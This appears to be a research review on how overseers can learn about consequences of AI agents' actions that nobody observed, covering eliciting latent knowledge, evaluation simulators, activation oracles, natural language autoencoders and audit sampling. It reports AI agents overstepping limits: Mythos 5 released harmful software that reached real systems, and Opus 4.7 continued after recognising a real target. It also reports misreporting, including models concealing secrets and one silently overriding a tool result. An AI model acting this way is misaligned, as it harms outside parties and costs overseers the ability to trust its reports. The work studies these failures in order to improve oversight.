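Mythos 5 released harmful software on a public service that it took to be part of the simulation, and the software ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that the model did not know existed. The model mistook signs of activity on outside systems for scripted parts of the test, and its overseers believed that nothing could leave the test environment. For a time, neither knew that the software had harmed the company, so this case fits the bottom right cell of the table in the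 first section especially well.

In other respects the case differs from the solvent example. The models had the concept of a real organisation on the real internet, and Mythos 5 explicitly considered that it might be dealing with one. In most of the runs, the problem was a false belief about a fact the models could represent, not a missing feature. The models had evidence against that belief as they worked, and so did anyone who read the transcripts. Because the incidents happened in tests rather than training, they do not show that an evaluator's feedback taught the models to behave this way.

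The false belief was hard to correct partly because almost any observation could fit it. Anthropic points out that security tests often include realistic details, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. Mythos 5 even treated the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Bobu and colleagues' warning about flexible models also applies, because an explanation that fits every observation never produces a misfit.

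An agent can have good reason to stop even if it thinks it is probably in a simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts with a 1% probability that its targets are real, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if they are real as if they are simulated. The probability rises to about 9%. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the harm to a real organisation would be less than about ten times the value of finishing the exercise. In the Opus 4.7 runs, however, the model had already recognised that the system was real, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

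## Can an agent report a consequence it never observed?

An overseer who suspects an unseen side effect can ask the agent about it. This is most promising when the agent knows more than its overseers, but even then, training may have taught it to give the answer they already believe. If the agent hasn't observed the consequence either, it may only be able to guess.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its controls are too complicated for the owner, so an AI system operates them. The system includes a predictor, which takes a camera recording and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would approve.

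Some of those actions may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video will look just as good. But if a thief covers the lens with a picture of a diamond, the predictor has to take the picture into account to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training such a system to report what it knows when people ask.

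The obvious method is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. Developers train it on simple situations, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. However, two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
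- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is still there. When the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

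Christiano and colleagues propose a series of remedies and look for a counterexample to each. For instance, one person could operate the vault in ways meant to fool another and then supply the correct answers. This would catch a reporter that imitates the fooled person. But a reporter that reasons as well as anyone can with human concepts would pass, and it would still miss a trick based on physics that people don't know.

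They therefore turned to penalties on how a reporter calculates its answers. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, which does not need a full model of human reasoning. But translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, so with a large enough predictor the human simulator becomes simpler. A penalty on computing time seemed more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But they found possible counterexamples to that too. Christiano nevertheless put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at perhaps 50%.

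### Knowledge that the system does not have

A solution to ELK must produce a system that never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge formally, but they list features that together would be strong evidence that a system knows a fact: the fact has observable effects, something in the system's calculations reliably tracks it, and this tracking helps the system do well at its training task.

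The vault has all these features, but the solvent example has none. A leak changes nothing that the cleaning machine senses or the evaluator rates, so tracking individual leaks would not improve the machine's predictions or its reward. A machine that wrongly answers "no leak" can therefore satisfy the problem statement, because it has no knowledge of the leak to report. ELK is about getting a system to report what it knows, which does not give it new knowledge.

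Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to questions that people already understand, and accept that important events may happen that people have no way of asking about. In one of their examples, tiny machines in a man's brain influence which number he picks when someone asks him for a random one. Christiano and colleagues do not expect the system to mention the machines, and would accept "randomness" as an explanation for his choice.

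This limit is a problem for overseers who have never thought of leaks, since they will not ask about them. In the vault, overseers can cover many kinds of tampering with a single question: whether the video shows what is really happening. Asking "Did anything happen that we would mind?" would cover side effects in the same way, but answering it requires a judgement about what people value. Christiano and colleagues place a similar question, how good an action's consequences are, well outside the version of the problem they try to solve.

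### Latent, truthful and honest

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams. Circles in these diagrams stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for utility, the score that training rewards. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides. Each fact has a probability that depends on its causes, so the diagram can represent a change of circumstances, such as a move to a hotter country, by changing those probabilities.

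The main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but neither the system nor its developers measure it directly. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but not to the system's decision. It also has no arrow from sunshine to the utility, because developers can't score an answer against a fact they don't observe.

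Three definitions follow.

- A latent variable is, as before, a fact that the agent does not observe. In the diagram, no arrow runs from it to the agent's decision.
- An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value.
- An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world and what it has observed.

A football referee can be honest without being truthful. If he trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he will occasionally repeat one of their mistakes. If his linesmen are always right but he wrongly believes they took bribes, he may overrule a correct call. In the second case, the error comes from his model of the world.

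Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. This condition is demanding because someone with a perfect model of the world and the agent's observations would have to be certain of the answer. The cleaning machine's observations never settle whether solvent has leaked, so even a perfectly honest machine may give false answers.

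In ELK, a "latent" fact is one that whoever asks the question can't directly observe, whether or not the agent can. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and lidar readings to a person. Both receive the same data, and neither directly observes the size and shape of the objects around the drone. But the person can't interpret the lidar points, so the drone may have a much better idea of what is there. Asking the agent can therefore be worthwhile even in the bottom right cell of the first section's table, if the agent has evidence and makes better use of it than the person does.

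### When training produces an evaluation simulator

Friedl and colleagues then add an evaluator that scores the agent's answer 1 if it matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. It is like a human simulator, except that the evaluator can also be another AI model or an automatic check.

Their first theorem concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given the agent's observations, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. An agent that maximises its score will then give the answer most likely to match the verdict, which is dishonest. So every robustly capable agent, meaning one that scores as highly as possible in all the training circumstances, is an evaluation simulator. Random slips need not have this effect.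 If an evaluator presses the wrong button 5% of the time, the truth is still the answer most likely to match the verdict.

The other theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no such mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. Telling the truth and matching the evaluator then earn the same score throughout training, so the score cannot distinguish an honest agent from an evaluation simulator. If nothing else in the training method favors one over the other, it may produce either.

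The two theorems rest on different assumptions. The theorem about learnable mistakes covers a single decision that affects nothing in the world except the score. That fits answering a question about a finished run, but not choosing between solvent and soap. The theorem about perfect feedback doesn't need this restriction, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, without estimating how likely one is. A method that produced honest agents 99% of the time would be consistent with this theorem, so "impossibility" in the paper's title means only that honesty can't be guaranteed.

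Developers may also be able to avoid the indifference that the theorem about perfect feedback assumes. They could examine how the agent calculates its answers as well as the answers, or use a method that happens to favour honest agents, for example because honesty is simpler to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with one possible method, which labels each training example with the reliability of its evaluator. Christiano and colleagues had already argued that developers would probably need to use more than behaviour, and their proposed penalties on complexity and computing time are attempts to do so. The theorem makes their argument precise but doesn't refute those proposals.

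Learnable mistakes by the evaluator are harder to deal with because they make an honest agent score lower than an evaluation simulator. A preference that only breaks ties is then not enough to favor the honest agent. Either the preference has to be strong enough to outweigh the lost score, or someone has to correct the evaluator.

### Asking the cleaning machine

Suppose the cleaning machine has learned from other buildings that solvent leaks in 20% of runs, but it has no evidence about any particular run. After each run with solvent, an overseer asks whether there was a leak. The machine always answers "no leak" because that is 80% likely to be true. It is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, even though it is wrong about one run in five.

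An evaluation simulator would give the same answer to an overseer who thinks leaks are rare. That overseer is wrong in 20% of runs, but the machine can't learn to predict these mistakes because nothing it observes distinguishes those runs from the others. Even a perfect solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would therefore make no difference here.

If the overseer asks for a probability instead, an honest machine answers 20%. An overseer who had assumed 5% would then switch to soap, which becomes the better choice at 7.5%. The machine knows no more than it did before, but the answer "no leak" didn't include its estimate.

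Gneiting (2017) proves in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that acting on the most probable answer is the best rule only if all mistakes are equally bad. In the solvent example, using soap when solvent would not have leaked loses 3 points, but using solvent when it leaks loses 37. The threshold for choosing soap is therefore far below the 50% at which the machine's answer would change to "leak".

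An imperfect drain sensor on the machine might give a particular reading in 90% of runs with a leak and 10% of runs without one. Since 20% of solvent runs leak, the reading would accompany a leak in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all solvent runs and be a false alarm in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The probability of a leak after the reading would therefore be 18/26, or about 69%.

| Drain sensor | Share of solvent runs | Probability of a leak | Honest best guess |
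|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the reading | 26% | 69% | Leak |
| Does not give it | 74% | 3% | No leak |

The machine's best guess is now wrong in 10% of runs instead of 20%, and it can identify the runs that need attention. Suppose a plumber's visit takes 5 points off the score and prevents 30 of the 40 points of damage if solvent has leaked. A visit after every run would gain an average of 0.2 × 30 − 5 = 1 point per run. A visit only when the machine reports a leak would gain 0.18 × 30 − 0.26 × 5 = 4.1 points. Solvent would then be worth 6.1 points, still less than soap's 7, but a building that had to use solvent would benefit a good deal from asking the machine for a report.

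The overseer may see the same reading and still reach a different conclusion. An overseer who starts from a 5% chance of a leak and interprets the sensor correctly arrives at 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%, so their best guess is still "no leak". If they use that guess to train the machine's answers, they make the same mistake every time the reading appears, and the machine can learn it. A machine that maximises its score will then answer "no leak" after every such reading, even though it assigns a 69% probability to a leak. Elicitation would be useful here, but ordinary feedback trains the machine to withhold the useful answer.

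### Training a system to give probabilities

Friedl and colleagues define honesty in terms of best guesses because it is conceptually simpler and because language models usually make plain assertions. They mention the older literature on proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for stating their real probabilities. One of these, the Brier score, gives a forecaster who reports probability r a penalty of (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If leaks occur in 20% of runs, the average penalty is

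0.2 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r²

This is smallest at r = 0.2, where it equals 0.16. Reporting zero gives 0.20, so the honest probability does better.

But someone has to supply x, and in the solvent example nobody observes it. An evaluator who fills in their best guess will enter zero every time. The penalty is then r², so the machine learns to report a probability of zero, which would lead the overseers to choose solvent. Developers could instead train the machine in buildings with probes, where they know x, and hope that it gives honest probabilities elsewhere. Training the vault's reporter on easy questions carries the same risk.

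Friedl and colleagues also say that no scoring rule can elicit a forecaster's most probable value. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) explains that this applies to continuous quantities. For outcomes that can be counted, rewarding correct answers elicits the most probable value. Developers can therefore reward an honest best guess about whether a leak occurred, as long as they can find out whether it did.

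Training only on best guesses may also leave the system without a probability to report. According to *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026), a system needs to represent only the most probable answer to be right as often as possible, but it must represent the probability itself to do as well as possible on the Brier score. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) proves that the probability cannot be recovered from a yes-or-no best guess whenever cases with the same best guess have different probabilities.

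A machine trained only to answer whether solvent leaked could therefore treat a 5% risk and a 20% risk as the same, since the answer is "no leak" in both cases. It may still distinguish them for another purpose, such as choosing between solvent and soap. These results describe the minimum a system needs to represent, and a real network may represent much more.

### When the concepts do not match

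If the machine has no variable for leaks, it has no belief about them to report. Friedl and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment. They also assume that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. They acknowledge that without these assumptions even defining an honest answer is hard, and they leave the problem to future work.

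*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent performing nearly as well as possible across a wide range of changed circumstances must have learned an approximate model of the causes of its utility. The theorem covers only facts that influence the utility, and only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the environment. The solvent example meets neither condition, because leaks do not influence the evaluator's ratings and the machine's choice of solvent causes them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the machine to have a variable for leaks.

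A system can also hold the relevant information in a form that does not match human concepts. In the vault, the predictor might have variables for what occupies each point in space but none for the diamond's location. A direct translator could search those points for the diamond and report the result in ordinary words. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the ELK report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which a system's internal concepts have no short description that people would recognise.

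For example, a cleaning machine might have no concept of a leak but record how much solvent it pumps out and how much it recovers. If a leak always shows up as a shortfall, the machine has the information, and a good translator could turn "two litres short" into "solvent has leaked". If the two amounts are the same whether or not solvent leaks, the records contain no information about leaks for a translator to use. An overseer who hears "no leak" can't tell from the answer alone which of these machines gave it. Inspecting the machine's internals may not tell them either, because, as *two challenges for elk* points out, a system's beliefs are difficult to distinguish from its other representations.

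Sometimes the human concept is faulty. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and an AI system that knows about viruses. If ten guests at a party catch flu, the researchers would want the system to say that miasma was present, because the word refers to something real in that case. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the system should say that there was no miasma, even though people might infer it. The researchers regard harder cases like these as a philosophical problem and do not count them against a proposed solution.

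One part of a system may also have knowledge that another part does not use. If the cleaning machine included a language model, that model might have learned from text that some solvents damage rubber seals, even though the planning software has no variable for leaks. Asking the language model could then produce a rough probability of a leak, perhaps one accurate enough to justify choosing soap over a solvent.

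## How well do current methods find out what a model knows?

Researchers have built several methods for extracting knowledge that language models leave out of their ordinary answers. To judge such a method, they need to know that the model had the knowledge. If a method finds nothing about a leak, it may have missed what the model knew, or the model may have known nothing.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives a model 50 attempts at the code for a term in a biomedical vocabulary, with some randomness in how it picks its words. The fact counts as latent knowledge if at least one attempt is right. This is reasonable for codes, which are hard to guess, but a model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question, such as whether solvent leaked, would almost certainly pass too. Researchers have therefore mostly relied on other evidence, either training the fact into the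 model themselves or showing that the model acts on it.

### Early tests

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022. The method uses a language model's activations, the numbers each layer of its network produces as it processes text. It takes many pairs of statements and their negations, and looks for a pattern in the activations that gives the probability that each statement is true. The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1, with one of them close to 1. The method doesn't require labels showing which statements are true. Harris and colleagues cite it as evidence that models contain information about truth that they do not reliably express.

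The objection is that other properties besides truth also flip between a statement and its negation. If a text describes a character with strong opinions, whether that character would agree flips too, and the search may find this property instead if it is more prominent. Overseers would need to know some correct answers to tell which property the search had found.

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer wrongly in certain contexts, such as when the prompt mentions the name Bob. *MechELK* (2026), which uses these models as a benchmark, describes them as retaining knowledge of the right answers. The same model answers correctly when the name is absent, which is good evidence for this description.

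The measurement-tampering benchmarks that Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues published in 2023 come closest to the case of a consequence hidden from every sensor people rely on. Each example pairs a text with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In some examples, every measurement is positive only because of tampering, and the task is to distinguish these from real successes. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but left room for improvement. As in the vault, the model can predict the measurements accurately, and the text gives it evidence of how they came about. The cleaning machine has no such evidence of a leak, so a method that scored perfectly on these benchmarks could still find nothing about the leak.

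### Labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) also looks for mutually consistent answers, but uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. Its algorithm, internal coherence maximisation, labels a set of claims as true or false without using any answers from outside the model.

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
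2. It picks another claim, shows the model the labelled ones, and takes the label that the model considers most likely.
3. It repairs contradictions. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be true, for example, so it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It compares the score of the whole set before and after the change.
5. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. A fall of 1 survives 37% of the time at T = 1 and almost never at T = 0.1.
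6. It returns to the second step, and may pick a claim that already has a label, which lets it correct early mistakes.

The score is

U = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions)

where P is the model's own probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. Developers then train the model on the finished labels.

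The algorithm worked as well as training on correct labels for questions about common misconceptions and for checking school mathematics. It beat training on labels from paid annotators at judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless. In a test of identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, five people were right about 60% of the time and the algorithm was right 80% of the time, the same as training on correct labels. Because the algorithm used no outside answers, these results are evidence that the models could already make the distinctions.

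Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their algorithm was bound to fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but did not tell the model. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with mentioning the sun.

The search would probably do worse than guessing on unobserved leaks. Suppose a model labels many solvent runs that look identical to it, 20% of which leaked. With the true labels, the model can do no better than predict "leak" with probability 0.2 for every run, which gives an average log probability of 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8, or about −0.50 per run. If every label is "no leak", the model can predict each one from the others almost perfectly, and the average is close to zero. The labels that miss every leak therefore score higher. In other tasks, counting contradictions can rule out giving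 every claim the same label, but it can't here, because it is logically possible that none of the runs leaked.

### Questions put to a model's activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such oracles on about a million examples. In these examples, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions the other model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or give the words just before or after the place the activations came from.

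They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as using a fact while denying that they know it, and their use of the fact shows that it is in the model. One kind gives hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and another adapts its replies to the user's gender. An oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. On a task with secret encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

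A technique that needs far fewer resources also did well. The investigator writes the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secret is", and lets the model finish it. The oracles matched or beat this kind of technique on two of the three tasks, and Cywiński and colleagues found the technique the most effective of the methods they tried. It requires no access to activations, but it works only if the model has a secret to finish the sentence with.

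In a different test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, including each person's favourite food and sport. When asked directly, the models gave the right fact more than 80% of the time. Oracles that received only the activations from a sentence containing the person's name found about 14% of the facts in the openly available models and 35% in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts may not have been fully present in those activations, since the openly available models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Still, an overseer who took an oracle's failure to find a fact as proof that the model didn't know it would usually have been wrong.

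*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles based on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, often answer "No" whatever the question. When the task was to detect whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time. But the probability of "Yes" that the oracle calculates before answering contained information its answers left out. That probability was higher for a case of flattery than for a case without it 83% of the time.

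This matters for side effects because a "No" would reassure an overseer. The overseer could still rank runs by the probability of "Yes" to decide which to inspect first. To choose a cut-off, the overseer would need some runs in which they know what happened.

### Descriptions without a question

An oracle answers only the questions people ask it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that describes an activation without being given a question. Each natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study, one of them truncated.

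1. Both copies first practise on summaries of texts that another model wrote, so that the descriptions start out readable.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for a small error, while ordinary training moves the reconstructor's estimate closer to h.
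5. The cycle repeats with new activations, with a penalty that keeps the verbaliser's language from drifting too far.

The trained systems accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Training does not check whether a description is true, and the descriptions make false statements about the text at a substantial rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur at neighbouring words.

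In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, though the descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 beforehand and registered that something was wrong as it answered. A separate technique for tracing which internal features influence an output confirmed that it had relied on the earlier calculation.

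The evidence is weaker when nobody can check what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to measure whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect. But they do not claim that a measured rate of 20% means the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

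In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for knowledge that a model cannot put into words. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to estimate an author's age, a book's period or a writer's native language. It nearly always did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, which suggests it had picked up clues it could not use in an answer. However, the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone. When the evidence is in the record, having a stronger model read it may therefore work better than inspecting a weaker model's activations.

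### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers planted most of these secrets through narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes that models make without being trained to make them. In one example, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

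The researchers collected many such experiments and had Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimate the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. Giving it activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or a third tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When a change did alter the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

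The result is discouraging for an overseer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file, because that overseer needs that kind of explanation. It is weaker evidence about whether tools can find hidden facts. The predictor without tools could already read the whole conversation, whereas an unobserved consequence does not appear in any record. A tool might help more if the agent had information that the record lacked.

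### Training for a better evaluator

Evaluation-conditioned training is meant to make a model's ordinary answers more reliable, so that nobody has to read its activations. Harris and colleagues label each training example with a description of its evaluator, then give the trained model a label describing a better evaluator than any in the training data.

Their clearest experiment used one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model said whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and measured how easily the evaluator was swayed. Accepting a right answer earned 1 or s, whichever was higher, and rejecting it earned nothing. If s is spread evenly over that range, a model that cannot see it earns as much on average by accepting everything as by checking the sums. A model that sees s in its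 prompt can learn that checking earns more when s is below 1. After training, the researchers set the value of s in the prompt to zero.

The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. Both experiments included a control with shuffled labels.

| Result | Before training | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
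|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| False-positive rate on sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments. On the sums, however, the model learned to follow the label in only six of the nine training runs, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user. The successful runs show that the model could check the sums all along. The political experiment did not involve a hidden fact, and even with correct labels, training made the model less even-handed than it was at the start.

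For the cleaning machine, a label might describe an evaluator who has a probe in the drain. If the machine had learned to use such labels, it might stop repeating an overseer's false belief about a drain sensor's reading. The label would not help a machine that has no drain sensor.

### "No leak" and "no information"

Bazzani and Mossing's third test is the closest to the case of a model that lacks the information it needs. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it reliably invented the missing fact without admitting it. Descriptions of its activations at the point of invention included phrases such as "mock license records". The same scoring falsely flagged about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without an invention. Results varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of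 their method.

The broken tool gave Qwen evidence that something was missing, much as "not specified" did in Liang and colleagues' product table. None of these experiments tests a model on a consequence of its own actions when it has only indirect evidence or no evidence of that consequence. The methods also can't reliably distinguish a model that believes something did not happen from one that has no information about it.

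| Method | What overseers get | What they may get if the model has no information |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | A probability that a statement is true | A confident value, because the search favours probabilities near 0 and 1 |
| Internal coherence maximisation | A label of true or false | Whichever label fits the others best |
| Activation oracle | An answer in words | "No", or a guess |
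| Natural language autoencoder | A description | A description that does not mention the subject |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | An answer in the form used in training | An answer in the same form |

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low. Bauer and colleagues partly remedy this by keeping only answers on which at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed. On the secret-word game, this raised one oracle's accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the questions. Disagreement between attempts shows that the oracle is unsure, but not whether the model under study lacked the fact or the oracle failed to find it.

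When an autoencoder's description omits a fact, the reason is just as unclear. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three possibilities: the activations do not contain the fact, mentioning it would not help the reconstructor, or the verbaliser has not yet learned to report it. The choice of layer matters too. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, an autoencoder trained on a middle layer revealed that a model was exploiting known flaws in reward models, while one trained on a later layer did not mention this. *MechELK* measures how often its method reports hidden knowledge where there is none, but this measure alone does not distinguish models that lack the knowledge from models that state it openly.

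An honest best guess has the same limit. If the weather system that Friedl and colleagues describe learns that its wind gauge has jammed, it estimates the wind from its other measurements or from how often the wind usually blows. Where wind is rare, it still answers "no wind", the same answer it would give if a working gauge had shown a calm day.

Probabilities would help if the machine reported them honestly and overseers compared them across many runs. With the imperfect drain sensor, the cleaning machine's reports would vary from run to run. Without a sensor, it would report 20% every time, so overseers could infer that it had no information about individual runs, even if nobody ever observed a leak. But a machine that reported close to 0% every time might have a good sensor in a building where nothing leaks, or it might have no variable for leaks.

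## What helps when neither party has the information?

If an agent has no information about a side effect, overseers can't discover it by questioning the agent or reading its activations. They have to get the information elsewhere or limit the damage without it. Both approaches depend on what somebody already knows or later notices.

| Response | What somebody has to know or notice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
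| Measure the consequence | That it is possible, and which instrument would detect it | The instrument and the time to use it |
| Inspect a random sample of runs | Where to look, and what the damage looks like | Many inspections if the damage is rare |
| Wait for outcomes and reports | Nothing beforehand, but somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the agent | The harm happens first |
| Restrict the agent | Which limit, or which familiar way of working, keeps unseen harm low | Useful work that the agent doesn't do |

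### The value of a test

Suppose the drain in the solvent example is equally likely to be sealed, so that solvent never leaks, or cracked, so that solvent leaks in 40% of runs. The overall leak rate is still 20%. Using solvent is worth 10 if the drain is sealed and 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −6 if it is cracked. Using soap is worth 7 either way.

Without a test, the best choice is soap, which scores 7 points. With a test that reveals the state of the drain, the overseers can use solvent if it is sealed and soap if it is cracked, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5. The test adds an average of 1.5 points per run. Drains change slowly, so the result of one test could be used for 100 runs, and the overseers should be willing to give up as many as 150 points for it.

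A less accurate test is worth less, and may be worth nothing. If the test is right 90% of the time, solvent is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4 after a "sealed" result, and the test adds 0.7 points per run. If it is right only 80% of the time, solvent is worth 6.8 after that result, which is less than soap. The overseers would then use soap whatever the result, so the test adds nothing.

These figures assume that the overseers know the odds. Without a test, a party that assigns probability x to a cracked drain would use solvent if x is below 3/16, and would value the test at 13x points per run. If x is above 3/16, it would use soap and value the test at 3(1 − x) points per run.

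| Probability given to a crack | Choice without a test | Value of the test, by the party's own calculation | True average gain from acting on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Soap | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 12.5% | Solvent | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 1% | Solvent | 0.13 | 6.5 |
| 0% | Solvent | 0 | 6.5 |

The second row is the evaluator from earlier sections who expects leaks in 5% of runs. The party in the last row has as much to gain as anyone, but it gives leaks a probability of zero, so it calculates that a test is worthless and never runs one. Even if someone else ran the test and found a leak, Bayes' rule would keep that probability at zero, and the party would have to conclude that the test was faulty.

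The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to keep at least a small probability for anything that is not logically impossible. Overseers can follow this advice, and if they give leaks a probability of just 1%, a test whose benefits add up over 100 runs already looks worth 13 points. A machine with no variable for leaks can't do the same, because it has nothing to assign that probability to.

### Opening the drain at random

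Overseers can also open the drain after a random selection of solvent runs. If 20% of runs leak, ten inspections have a 10.7% chance (0.8^10) of finding no leaks. If only 1% of runs leak, overseers need about 300 inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Solvent is the better choice as long as it leaks in fewer than 7.5% of runs, so the overseers don't need to rule out every leak. If the true rate were 7.5% or more, the chance of 39 inspections in a row finding no leak would be less than 5%. Each inspection lowers the score by 5 points, so 39 lower it by 195. Solvent can beat soap by at most 3 points per run, so the overseers need at least 65 more runs to make up the loss. In a building with only a few runs left, they should use soap and skip the inspections.

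Overseers usually also have a cheap judgement of every run, such as a language model's reading of the log. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine such judgements with a limited number of human audits to estimate an average. In its simplest form, each run contributes

m + (R / π) × (y − m)

where m is the prediction from the cheap judgements, π is the probability that a person audits the run, R is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and y is the result of the audit. Suppose the cheap judge always predicts "no leak" and people inspect 5% of runs. Each leak they find then counts as 20. Over 1,000 runs with 200 leaks, about 50 inspections find about 10 leaks, which gives the right total of 200.

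The estimate is right on average however bad the cheap judges are, even if they all make the same mistakes, as long as every run has some chance of being audited. Overseers who audit only suspicious runs lose this guarantee. Gao and colleagues also simulated 10,000 items with three judges to compare ways of choosing what to audit. Auditing where the judges disagreed did markedly worse than auditing at random, and auditing where they were undecided did about as well as random. The best practical rule used past audits to estimate which results were hardest to predict, and it saved about 10% of the human work. This modest saving in simulation suggests that overseers who can't use such a rule lose little by auditing at random.

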